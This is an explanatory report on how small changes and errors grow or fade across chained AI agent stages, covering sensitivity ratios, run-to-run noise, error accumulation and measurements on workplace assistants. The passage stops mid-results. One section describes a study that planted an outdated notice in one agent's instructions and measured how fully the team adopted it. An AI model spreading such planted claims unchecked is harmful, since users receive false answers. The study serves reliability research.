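# Perturbation amplification in multi-step AI agent systems

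## What it means for a change to be amplified in a chain of AI components

An AI agent is a program in which a language model makes plans, calls other software, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Many agents split this work among several components, each of which uses the output of earlier ones. Perturbation amplification is the growth of a small change at one component, such as a different wording or a wrong figure, as it passes through later components. A change can also shrink along the way, which engineers call damping or absorption.

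An office assistant whose layout follows the workplace example in *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) illustrates such a chain. An employee asks whether they can carry leftover holiday into next year. A rewriter, which is one call to a language model, takes the question and the conversation so far and produces search queries, such as "annual leave carry-over rules". A retrieval stage uses the queries to search the company's files and returns a list of documents. A planner, another model call, takes the queries and documents and produces a short structured record of the request type, the next task and any remaining tasks. Here the next task is a lookup in the personnel database, which takes an employee number and returns a figure of seven unused days. A composer then uses the documents, the plan and the figure to write the answer, which is that five of the seven days carry over until the end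 of March.

Each of these components is a stage, and the log of what they all did in one run is a trace. The composer reads both the plan and the documents, so a change in the search results can reach the answer directly or through the plan. The planner can also trigger another search or tool call before the composer writes anything.

If the employee types "vacation" instead of "holiday", the rewriter could plausibly produce a slightly different query, leading the search to rank last year's policy above this year's and the answer to give the wrong deadline. The search could also plausibly return the same documents for both queries, so that the difference disappears by the second stage.

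The pessimistic view has had more publicity. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls the agent's chain of actions an "error amplifier", in which a small early mistake keeps growing until the task fails. Its example is an agent that repairs a network: it measures the speed, checks the status, passes the resulting error code to a diagnosis tool and restarts the server that the diagnosis names. A wrong code from the status check would make the later steps go wrong. But the paper introduces the amplifier claim with the word "Intuitively", and then tests whether agents make valid plans, not whether mistakes grow.

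A year later, the engineers who built Claude's research feature reported something similar from practice. Their system has a lead agent that plans a search and sets other agents to work in parallel. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), they write that in agentic systems "minor changes cascade into large behavioral changes", that "errors compound", and that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter the other agents' behaviour. These observations deserve some weight because they come from people who ran the system at scale, though the post gives no measurements of the effects. The engineers also report some evidence in the other direction, since telling an agent that a tool was failing and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well.

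### Three meanings of "compounding"

Part of the trouble is that people use one word for three processes.

In the strict sense, a change is amplified when it grows as it passes through the chain. For example, changing one word in a query might change a third of the documents in the search results, which in turn might make the answer unrecognisable.

A difference may also persist without growing. If the personnel database returns four days where the true figure is seven, every later stage may copy the four unchanged, and the final answer differs from the correct one by a single digit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example from data analysis. One run of an agent queries a database for customers whose status is "active", and another run queries it for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The text of the two queries is nearly the same, but they count different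 sets of customers.

Failures may also accumulate simply because there are many steps. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, all ten succeed in 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 59.9% of runs. *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) and many similar warnings rely on this calculation. A chain can lose about 40% of its runs this way even if no mistake makes a later one more likely, so a success rate that falls as tasks get longer is poor evidence of amplification.

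The three can also differ in the other direction, as when half the documents change but the composer, which needed only one of them, writes the same answer. Anthropic's phrase about errors seems to refer mostly to persistence, since the post ties it to agents that keep state across many tool calls. The post also describes a failed step that sends the agent onto an entirely different trajectory. This is a path change, meaning that the run uses a different tool, branch or number of loops, rather than only producing different text along the same route.

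### Comparing two runs

To find out what a change does, an experimenter does paired runs of the same task, one clean and one with the change, and compares the two traces stage by stage. The experimenter can alter the question at the start, or replace one stage's output from the clean run and re-run everything after it with all other inputs held fixed. The second method shows more precisely where an effect begins.

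The deliberate change is called a perturbation. Some perturbations keep the meaning of the information, such as replacing "holiday" with "vacation". Others, called faults, make the information wrong or remove it. *AgentDiff* (2026), for instance, compares rewording with changes of presentation, while *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupts the information that reaches an agent and leaves the task itself valid. Good behaviour depends on the kind of perturbation. An ideal system gives the same answer after a harmless rewording. After a fault, the final answer should match that of the clean run only if a later stage could detect the problem, and a system that reports a missing document may be doing better than one that gives an unchanged answer.

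Comparing traces requires a number for how far apart two outputs are, and the stages produce different kinds of output. Nilayam and Nayak therefore pick the measure according to the type:

| Output | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as the type of request | 0 if equal, 1 if different | "question" against "complaint": 1 |
| Set, such as the documents found | 1 − (shared items ÷ all distinct items) | 15 shared out of 25 distinct: 0.4 |
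| Ranked list | edits that turn one list into the other ÷ length | A, B, C, D against B, A, C, D: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Number | difference ÷ larger value | 5 against 4: 0.2 |
| Text | 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings | same text: 0 |

Suppose the clean and perturbed runs each return 20 documents, and 15 of them are the same. Each run then has 5 documents that the other lacks, so there are 25 distinct documents in all. The shared part is 15/25 = 0.6, so the set distance is 0.4. This is higher than 0.25, the fraction of the list that was replaced, because the measure counts both the documents that left and the ones that came in.

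To measure the distance between two text passages, a small model turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction. Passages with similar meanings get similar directions, and the distance depends on the angle between them. This measure recognizes paraphrases well but is poor at detecting factual differences, so "five days carry over" and "three days carry over" will usually have a small distance between them.

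For a structured record such as the planner's, the distance between two versions is a weighted average of the distances between their matching fields. With five equally weighted fields, changing one category and nothing else gives a distance of 0.2, even if that field decides which tool the system calls next. Nilayam and Nayak suggest double weight for fields that affect the route and zero weight for fields that no later stage reads, although they weighted all fields equally in their own experiments. Whatever the weights, the route has to be compared separately, because an average can hide a change in it.

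### The sensitivity ratio

The sensitivity ratio of a stage is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of the change in its input, with both changes measured as distances. The stage amplifies the change if the ratio is above 1 and damps it if the ratio is below 1.

Suppose the two queries in the holiday example are 0.10 apart. The example leaves out the planner and the tool for simplicity. The search returns seven documents for each query, and six are the same, so there are eight distinct documents and the distance is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The composer's two answers are 0.05 apart. The ratio is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 for retrieval and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for the composer. Over both stages it is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, which is the product of the two ratios. An engineer who looked only at the search results would report that the change had more than doubled, even though the answer the employee sees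 had hardly changed.

The example also shows a weakness of the ratio. The 0.10 is a distance between texts and the 0.25 is a distance between sets, so the two aren't necessarily on the same scale, and part of the 2.5 may come from the choice of distance measures. Ratios near 1 are the most fragile, since another reasonable measure could change a stage from amplifier to absorber, and Nilayam and Nayak say the same of their own ratios. The overall ratio of 0.5 is less fragile because the 0.25 cancels in the multiplication, so only the distance measures at the two ends matter. If both ends are text, those distances are at least of the same kind.

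A single pair is weak evidence, so in practice researchers average the ratio over many pairs. When Nilayam and Nayak measured it on real workplace assistants, they found some values above 1 and some below.

### The noise floor

All of this assumes that the change caused the difference, which is often false because two runs of an agent on exactly the same input also differ. The noise floor is the size of that difference. Nilayam and Nayak compute it for each stage as the average distance between that stage's outputs in runs with identical inputs.

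One source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to the scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In practice, answers to the same question can still vary at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the token with the highest score.

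In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave the explanation that later work mostly follows. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, if a computer adds 10<sup>20</sup> to 0.1 and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it calculates 10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A fixed order would give the same result every time. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch and changes the order to suit the batch's size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. This shifts the last digits of the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The model usually picks the same token anyway, but when two are almost tied, the shift can make it pick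 the other one and continue from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, such routines increased the time for the same load from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes prompts that yield different tokens when run alone and in a batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*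 (2025) reports that the number and type of processors also affect the output. Web pages and databases can also change between two runs, whatever the model's settings.

These small differences can affect more steps in an agent. The model picks a token and continues from it, and then, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the agent turns the finished text into an action and continues from whatever the action returned. One different token can therefore lead the agent to use a different tool. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, repeating each configuration ten times. Depending on the configuration, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst and best runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the gap. Runs typically diverged within the first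 few percent of their tokens and then pursued different solutions. The noise floor therefore comes partly from the amplification that experimenters are trying to measure.

Run-to-run variation affects the actions an agent takes as well as its wording. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences in every ten runs of an agent on the same question. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found less variation in the sequence of actions. Across 1,140 traces on 19 tasks, agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools, and that variation had no significant relation to success. The studies used different tasks and models, so the baseline variation is worth measuring on each system. To find which stage creates the variation, Nilayam and Nayak look for pairs of runs in which a stage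 received byte-identical inputs. If its outputs still differ, the stage itself is a source.

In the holiday question, the two answers were 0.05 apart after the rewording. If two clean runs of the original question already give answers 0.04 apart on average, the rewording accounts for about 0.01, and the ratio over the two stages falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Subtraction is a rough correction, since effect and noise may not simply add, but it is much better than none. Noise can also make a stage appear to amplify a change when it doesn't. If the input to a stage changes by 0.02 and the change has no effect on its output, but the output varies by 0.10 between any two runs, the uncorrected ratio is 5. This problem gets worse as the perturbation gets smaller, which is partly why Nilayam and Nayak leave out pairs with an input difference of 0.01 or less.

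Measuring amplification requires at least two undisturbed runs, to show how much the results vary without any change. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps and inserted a passage partway through. Kaplanski then sorted the final texts into groups and checked whether the disturbed run ended in the same group as an undisturbed one. With the longer insertions, about 67% did not. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different groups about 35% of the time, so the insertion accounts for only about 32 percentage points, less than half of the original 67.

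## What mathematical models of chained stages predict

Researchers use four kinds of model to predict what happens to a change over many stages. They multiply sensitivity ratios, describe a team of agents as a matrix of influences, combine chances of failure, or track how much information is left. The models rest on different assumptions, and their predictions can differ on whether the change grows or fades.

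### Ratios multiply along a path

In a strict pipeline, each stage sees only the output of the stage before it. Let d<sub>0</sub> be the distance between the clean and perturbed inputs, and d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>4</sub> the distances between the outputs of four successive stages. The ratio over the whole chain is

d<sub>4</sub>/d<sub>0</sub> = (d<sub>1</sub>/d<sub>0</sub>) × (d<sub>2</sub>/d<sub>1</sub>) × (d<sub>3</sub>/d<sub>2</sub>) × (d<sub>4</sub>/d<sub>3</sub>),

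because the middle distances cancel, as they did with two stages. If the four stages have ratios of 3, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.1, the overall ratio is 0.29. Two of the stages amplify the change, and one of them triples it, yet the final output changes less than a third as much as the input did. Without the last stage the ratio would be 2.9. One strongly damping stage can therefore outweigh several amplifiers.

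For a single pair of runs, the product rule is arithmetic, provided none of the intermediate distances is zero. Multiplying average ratios, as Nilayam and Nayak do, adds an assumption, because the result can be wrong when ratios at different stages are correlated. Suppose half of all questions double a change at each of two stages, and the other half halve it at each. The average ratio is 1.25 per stage, so the product rule gives 1.56, but the true overall ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.1. If the questions that double a change at one stage halve it at the other, the true ratio is always 1. On one workplace assistant, the product came within about 4% of the ratio measured directly, so such correlations seem to have mattered little there.

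Many systems also have more than one path, like the two from the search results to the composer in the holiday example. If the direct path has a ratio of 0.3 and the path through the planner has a ratio of 0.2, the combined ratio for a small change is at most 0.5, and it is lower if the two effects offset each other. Nilayam and Nayak suggest using regression to find out how the paths interact.

Engineers often want a guarantee instead of an average, so they multiply the stages' Lipschitz constants. A stage's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio it can produce for any pair of inputs. Suppose each of four stages typically has a ratio of 0.5 but can reach 7. The typical overall ratio is 0.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.06, while the worst-case bound is 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401. The system reaches that bound only if the same change hits the most sensitive point of all four stages. Since most of the distances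 used here cannot exceed 1, the initial change would also have to be smaller than about 0.0004 to be amplified that much. A worst-case bound is informative mainly when it is below 1, because it then rules out amplification.

### Thresholds

Some stages have no upper limit on how much they can amplify a small change. A search that returns the ten best-scoring documents returns a different set only when the eleventh-ranked document overtakes the tenth. A planner that chooses between tools changes its choice only when another tool becomes the better option. A small change therefore has no effect unless the competing documents or tools are nearly tied, in which case even an arbitrarily small change can have a large effect.

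The following calculation is original to this report. Each question has a smallest input change that would cross a boundary. If these smallest changes are spread evenly near zero, a change of size d crosses a boundary with probability r·d, where r is larger when boundaries are denser. If crossing makes the output jump by J, the average output change is r·d·J. Dividing by d gives a mean ratio of output change to input change of r·J, which does not depend on d.

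With r = 2, J = 0.6 and d = 0.05, one pair in ten crosses a boundary and has a ratio of 0.6/0.05 = 12. The other nine have a ratio of 0. The mean is 1.2, so the stage counts as an amplifier even though it absorbs nine changes out of ten. If d is 0.01, one pair in fifty crosses a boundary, with a ratio of 60, and the mean is again 1.2.

A mean ratio of 1.2 can therefore describe a stage that enlarges every change by a fifth, or one that removes nearly all changes and greatly enlarges a few. The median can distinguish the two. In Nilayam and Nayak's data, the mean ratio from the rewriter to retrieval was 1.13 and the median was 0.65, which suggests the uneven kind. The median was not zero, so the real stage also had some gradual response. Small tests can easily miss rare jumps. If each change has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a jump, a test of 20 pairs has a 67% chance of finding no effect.

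Thresholds also limit compounding, because the first crossing can make the change so large that the next stage can add little. Suppose a second stage with the same r and J follows. After a jump of 0.6, the formula r·d would give an impossible crossing probability of 1.2, so at most the second stage jumps every time the first one does. The average final change is then at most 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the overall ratio is at most 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, whereas the product rule gives 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

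### Loops and teams as a matrix of influences

When stages form a loop, a change can return to where it started, so the product of stage ratios has no last term. Suppose a writer and a reviewer exchange drafts, and in each round each keeps 0.5 of its own previous error and adds 0.6 of the other's. If the writer starts with an error of 0.010 and the reviewer with none, their errors are 0.005 and 0.006 after one round and about 0.006 each after two. The total grows by 10% per round, from 0.0100 to 0.0110 to 0.0121, even though both factors are below 1. With 0.4 instead of 0.6, the total would shrink by 10% per round.

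The influences form a matrix, here with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is the factor by which errors eventually grow or shrink per round. A small error grows if the spectral radius is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Here it is 1.1, so small errors grow. The growth has a limit because an agent cannot be more than entirely wrong.

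Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, apply this to a false claim that spreads through a team of agents. Let s<sub>i</sub>(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. The model is

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) × [1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − β s<sub>j</sub>(t))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. An agent drops the claim with probability δ per round, and each agent that holds the claim has a separate chance β of passing it to each reader. While few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies to a matrix with growth factor 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the table of who reads whom. The claim therefore spreads if βρ is greater than δ.

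In this model, the spread of a claim depends heavily on which agents read each other's output. With five agents, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, ρ is 4 if every agent reads all the others. The number of agents holding the claim then initially grows by 20% per round and levels off when about 46% of them hold it. If four workers communicate only with a central coordinator, ρ is 2 and the growth factor is exactly 1. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 and the growth factor is 0.8, so the claim should fade.

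To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it exactly in each of five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. The fitted curves closely followed the observed ones, but this is weaker support than it looks because the model has two adjustable numbers and each curve had only four points to fit. The agents also had no reason to correct a meaningless codeword, and the fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025. With δ so close to zero, almost any loop satisfies the growth condition, so the experiment did not test whether spreading stops below the threshold.

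The chain contradicts the condition, because the codeword reached 92% of the agents even though the chain's spectral radius is 0. The spectral radius describes growth through repeated circulation, but a codeword can spread along a chain without circulating, since each agent can pass it to the next and also keep repeating it. For a strict pipeline, the relevant quantity is the chance of being passed on at each link, so the product rule applies again.

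Xie and colleagues also put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into one agent's instructions in each of six common agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice in every run, and in the sixth, 89% did on average, even though some teams included a reviewer. These rates probably overstate how far an incidental error would spread, because an instruction carries more authority than a mistake in another agent's message. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, the notice reached all agents when it started with the coordinator, but only 16% and 10% when it started with a worker. The matrix model correctly predicts that the coordinator has more influence, but it underestimates the difference. For a coordinator with three workers, it gives the coordinator √3 ≈ 1.7 times a worker's weight, whereas the measured differences were 6-fold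 and 10-fold.

Xie and colleagues describe their growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. The model gives every agent the same β and δ, but a writer and a reviewer with different instructions are unlikely to share the same values. It also treats the agents' influences on a reader as independent, which is unlikely when the agents run on the same language model.

### Accumulating failures and recovery

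The earlier figure of 60% for ten steps at 95% each assumes that steps fail independently, have the same success rate and never repair an earlier failure. On these assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a task can have ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate falls to s, where p is the probability that each step succeeds. For a 50% success rate, this gives about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks minor on a test of single steps but makes the feasible task ten times as long. Voting is one way to improve the success rate per step. If a step succeeds 95% of the time, a majority vote over three independent attempts is right 99.3% of the time.

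The assumption of no recovery is often the least realistic. Suppose a correct state goes wrong with probability 0.05 per step, and a later step repairs a wrong state with probability 0.2. If w is the share of runs in a wrong state, it changes according to

w(t+1) = 0.8 w(t) + 0.05 (1 − w(t)).

The share of runs in a wrong state, w, stops changing when as many runs go wrong as recover at each step. This happens at w = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2, so in the long run 20% of runs, rather than 100%, are in a wrong state at any given step.

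| Steps | Correct without recovery | Correct with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% |

The right-hand column applies only when the final state is all that matters, as with a program that passes its tests after several failed versions, and not when an intermediate mistake has lasting effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Repair must also be possible at the stage in question. A wrong figure in a report survives only if every remaining stage fails to correct it, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each of those stages.

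### The half-life of an agent

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay. Its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 79% of 20-minute ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to 170 software and research tasks for which the evaluation organisation METR had estimated human completion times.

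Ord found that this one-number model fitted the data about as well as METR's two-number curve, and took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its half-life, or about a third. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 80% lengths are a sixth to a quarter of the 50% lengths. Agents thus fail more often on short tasks, relative to long ones, than a constant failure rate would suggest.

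One interpretation is that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that later curve fits by Hamilton suggested this, and that Ord concluded in 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose half the tasks have a constant 2% failure rate per step and the other half a constant 20%. The average failure rate in the first step is 11%. After ten steps, most surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average falls to 4%.

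Zhao proves that this problem cannot be solved with such data. METR's fitted curves are compatible with a constant or even rising failure rate within each task, however precisely the curves are measured. Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for the five strongest models in an older release of the data. This analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than they would be as a short task.

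The assumption was false in Zhao's own experiment. A model was given 100 chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. It attempted each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. It got all 24 of those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long version. Two more experiments on the same model, each with 100 new chains, found a difference in the same direction. A second model, tested with 48 and 96 steps, had a gap of 32 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second.

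Errors also became more frequent in the later part of these runs. In the initial experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps correct was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if each chain had a constant failure rate. The formula p<sup>t</sup> was therefore too optimistic here, although the recovery model shows how it can also be too pessimistic. Zhao's calculations are much simpler than agent tasks, but they show that a step's success rate can depend on the length of the whole task.

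*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an analysis of 10,664 runs by nine models, supports the simple formula as a description of overall success. A constant proportional decline fitted best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed near perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. The paper calls the decline a mathematical certainty, but these eight exceptions do not support that claim. Zhao's argument also implies that even a good fit does not establish a constant failure rate within runs.

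### Errors that cause further errors

None of these curves shows whether one mistake makes another more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this directly by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived each turn. They replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones and measured how often the models updated the total correctly at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake carried forward in the total was not counted as a new one.

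The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began. Larger models performed better with a long but correct history, and some with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. They still got worse when the history contained errors. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns reduced it.

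Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the experiments, these models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Self-conditioning is therefore most relevant to stages that use a fast model without reasoning. It is unlikely to explain Zhao's results, because both models Zhao tested reasoned before answering.

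The strength of the feedback determines whether the error rate levels off or keeps rising. Suppose, for illustration, that a step fails 2% of the time after a correct history, and that each percentage point of errors in the history adds 0.5 points to the failure rate. The long-run error rate w then satisfies w = 0.02 + 0.5w, which gives 4%. If each point of past errors adds 0.9 points, the long-run rate is 20%. If it adds 1 point or more, errors increase until nearly every step fails. This is the spectral radius condition again, with a single number in place of the matrix. Published results show that the feedback exists but do not give its strength for a working agent.

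### Information that a stage drops

A change can also disappear because a stage discards information. Suppose a policy document gives one of four equally likely deadlines for using leftover holiday: the end of March, June, September or December. The summary records only that the deadline is in the first half of the year. A composer that sees only the summary has to guess between March and June, and will be right half the time, however capable it is.

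In information theory, the mutual information between two things is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The full document provides two bits of information about the deadline, enough to pick one of four options, and the summary provides one. The data processing inequality states that in a strict pipeline from source X through summary Z to answer Y, I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so the answer cannot contain more information about the source than the summary does. Later stages can restore the lost bit only if they get the source again, which is called re-grounding.

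A low sensitivity ratio can mean that a stage ignores information that matters. A composer has a ratio of 0 if it gives the same answer whether the employee types "holiday" or "vacation", a difference it should ignore. It also has a ratio of 0 if it gives the same answer whether the policy says March or June, even though the correct answer depends on the month. A stage that always returned the same text would have a ratio of 0 for every perturbation.

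*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which one model summarises long documents and a second answers questions from the summaries. On questions about medical records, increasing the summariser from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while increasing the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. This pattern fits the inequality, since a better answering model cannot use information that the summary leaves out. Of the summarisers' errors, 33% were summaries with no answer, 30% were summaries that lacked necessary details, and 36% were summaries with a wrong answer.

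Their results also show that the theory does not always predict performance in practice. On the medical records, the best combinations of summariser and answering model beat GPT-4o reading the full documents by four percentage points. The full documents contain at least as much information as their summaries, but a model does not necessarily use everything in a long text. Giving a later stage the source again therefore gives it access to anything the earlier stage left out, but may not improve its answer.

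Measuring the loss is also difficult. An estimate by He and colleagues compares how probable a summary is given its own document with how probable it is given the other documents in the collection. This mainly shows whether the summary identifies its document. With 20 documents the estimate cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub> 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, and a summary could reach that value by naming the patient, even if it omitted the dose the doctor needs. The estimate still correlated well with performance in their tests, most of which used models without reasoning and a single pass from summariser to reader.

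### Inherited and new uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, use mutual information to divide an agent's uncertainty at each step into a new part and an inherited part. The new part is what remains when all earlier decisions are fixed. The inherited part comes from the fact that those decisions could have been different:

total uncertainty = uncertainty given the earlier decisions + mutual information with the earlier decisions.

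Suppose an agent is equally likely to query an old or a new personnel database. If it queries the old one, it answers "four days" 90% of the time and "five days" otherwise. If it queries the new one, the proportions are reversed. Over many complete runs, both answers are equally common, so the total uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Once the database is known, only 0.47 bits remain. The other 0.53 bits come from the choice of database, and someone who re-ran only the last step would miss them.

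Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require running every possible sequence of decisions. UProp samples a few complete runs, draws several alternative decisions at each step, and estimates this uncertainty from how much those alternatives differ. In tests with operating-system tasks and multi-step questions, UProp improved the detection of wrong results by 2.3% to 11% over methods that evaluate each step separately, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong result as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one.

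The shortcut assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. This fails near a threshold, where changing one word in a query can bring up a different document. The estimate also depends only on how varied the earlier decisions were, not on how strongly the next step responded to them. If a rewriter produces five very different queries that all find the same document, UProp still counts their variety as uncertainty passed on to the next step. UProp can therefore help flag unreliable runs, but it doesn't show which stages amplify a change and which absorb it.

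## Two workplace assistants and a question-answering pipeline measured link by link

In May 2026, Nilayam and Nayak of the software company ServiceNow published QUIVER, a set of measures calculated from traces without a second language model to judge the outputs. They applied it to two workplace assistants in regular use and a public question-answering system, with more than 8,200 traces in all. In each system, differences between runs tended to grow at some links and shrink where the last stage wrote its answer from documents. But the published ratios exaggerate the growth because of how they average small and large changes.

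### The three systems

System P extends the layout of the holiday example. Three stages process the question at the same time: a rewriter produces search queries, a classifier labels the message (for example as small talk), and a third stage checks whether the conversation already contains enough information. The planner then chooses among company search, web search and a database of linked facts, and enters a loop of up to five rounds. In each round it can call a tool, search again or hand over to the composer.

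System Q has no such loop. A fast and a slow language model plan the response in parallel, and a selection step picks one plan. Simple questions take a short path, while others go through company search, a reranker that reorders the results, and a generator that writes the answer.

The public system uses DSPy, an open-source toolkit for chaining model calls. It answers questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A model writes a query, a search returns passages, the model writes a second query, another search follows, and the model answers. The chain has no branches, but it isn't quite a strict pipeline because the passages from the first search also feed into the answer.

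### Accidental and deliberate differences

Most of the data come from repeated runs with nothing changed. For P and the DSPy chain, Nilayam and Nayak ran 500 questions three times each, which gives 1,500 pairs of runs with the same question. For Q, they used 1,497 traces from replayed production requests, with 209 distinct messages, and compared every pair of traces that shared a message. Frequent messages dominate the resulting 24,693 pairs, because a message that occurs 100 times contributes 4,950 pairs, while one that occurs three times contributes three.

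The researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, yet the first DSPy query still differed by more than 0.01 in 1,344 of the 1,500 pairs. They use these accidental differences in place of deliberate perturbations. If the rewriter produces two different queries for one question, they can measure from the traces how much the search results then differ. Any company that keeps traces can do this with little extra effort. The method's weakness is that stages can vary together without affecting each other. For example, an ambiguous question could make the rewriter, the planner and the composer all less stable.

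They therefore also ran experiments on P. In 3,183 pairs, they changed the output of an early stage and re-ran every stage after it. They replaced the rewriter's instructions with other versions, flipped the classifier's labels, or forced the verdict that the conversation already contained enough information.

### Ratios in the first assistant

Nilayam and Nayak supplement each link's average sensitivity ratio with occurrence-lift, which does not depend on the size of the changes. Occurrence-lift is the probability that the later stage's output changes when the earlier stage's output changes, minus the probability that it changes when the earlier stage's output does not.

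| Link in P | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → retrieval | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| Rewriter → planner | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| Classifier → planner | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| Retrieval → planner | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| Retrieval → composer | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
| Planner → composer | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

Two links have a mean ratio above 1, but every median is below 1, so each link in P damped the difference in a typical pair. On those two links, 52% to 65% of pairs had a ratio below 1, while 12% to 23% had one above 1.5, with a maximum of about 7. Nilayam and Nayak attribute the large ratios to one-word query changes that brought different documents into the results and to category changes that altered how the composer worked.

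The lift of 0.994 means that the search results changed almost every time the queries did and almost never otherwise, so retrieval in P passes on variation but creates hardly any. By contrast, the planner's output changed in 943 pairs and the rewriter's in only 421, so much of the planner's variation must come from something other than the rewriter, probably the planner itself.

A low lift is harder to interpret. The lift of 0.04 from retrieval to composer could mean that most changes in the documents don't affect the composer's output, or that the composer's wording varies between almost any two runs. If the text differed in 94% of pairs with identical documents and in 98% of pairs with different ones, the lift would be 0.04 even if the documents determined what the answer says. In P, at least one stage's output differed in 92.4% of all pairs, so variation in wording probably explains part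 of the low lift.

### Why the largest ratios are too large

The other two systems have much higher ratios. In Q, the mean ratio is 3.6 from the fast planner to company search, 9.0 from the fast planner to the reranker, and 0.341 from the reranker to the generator. In the DSPy chain, it is 3.23 from the first query to the second and 0.28 from the second search to the answer.

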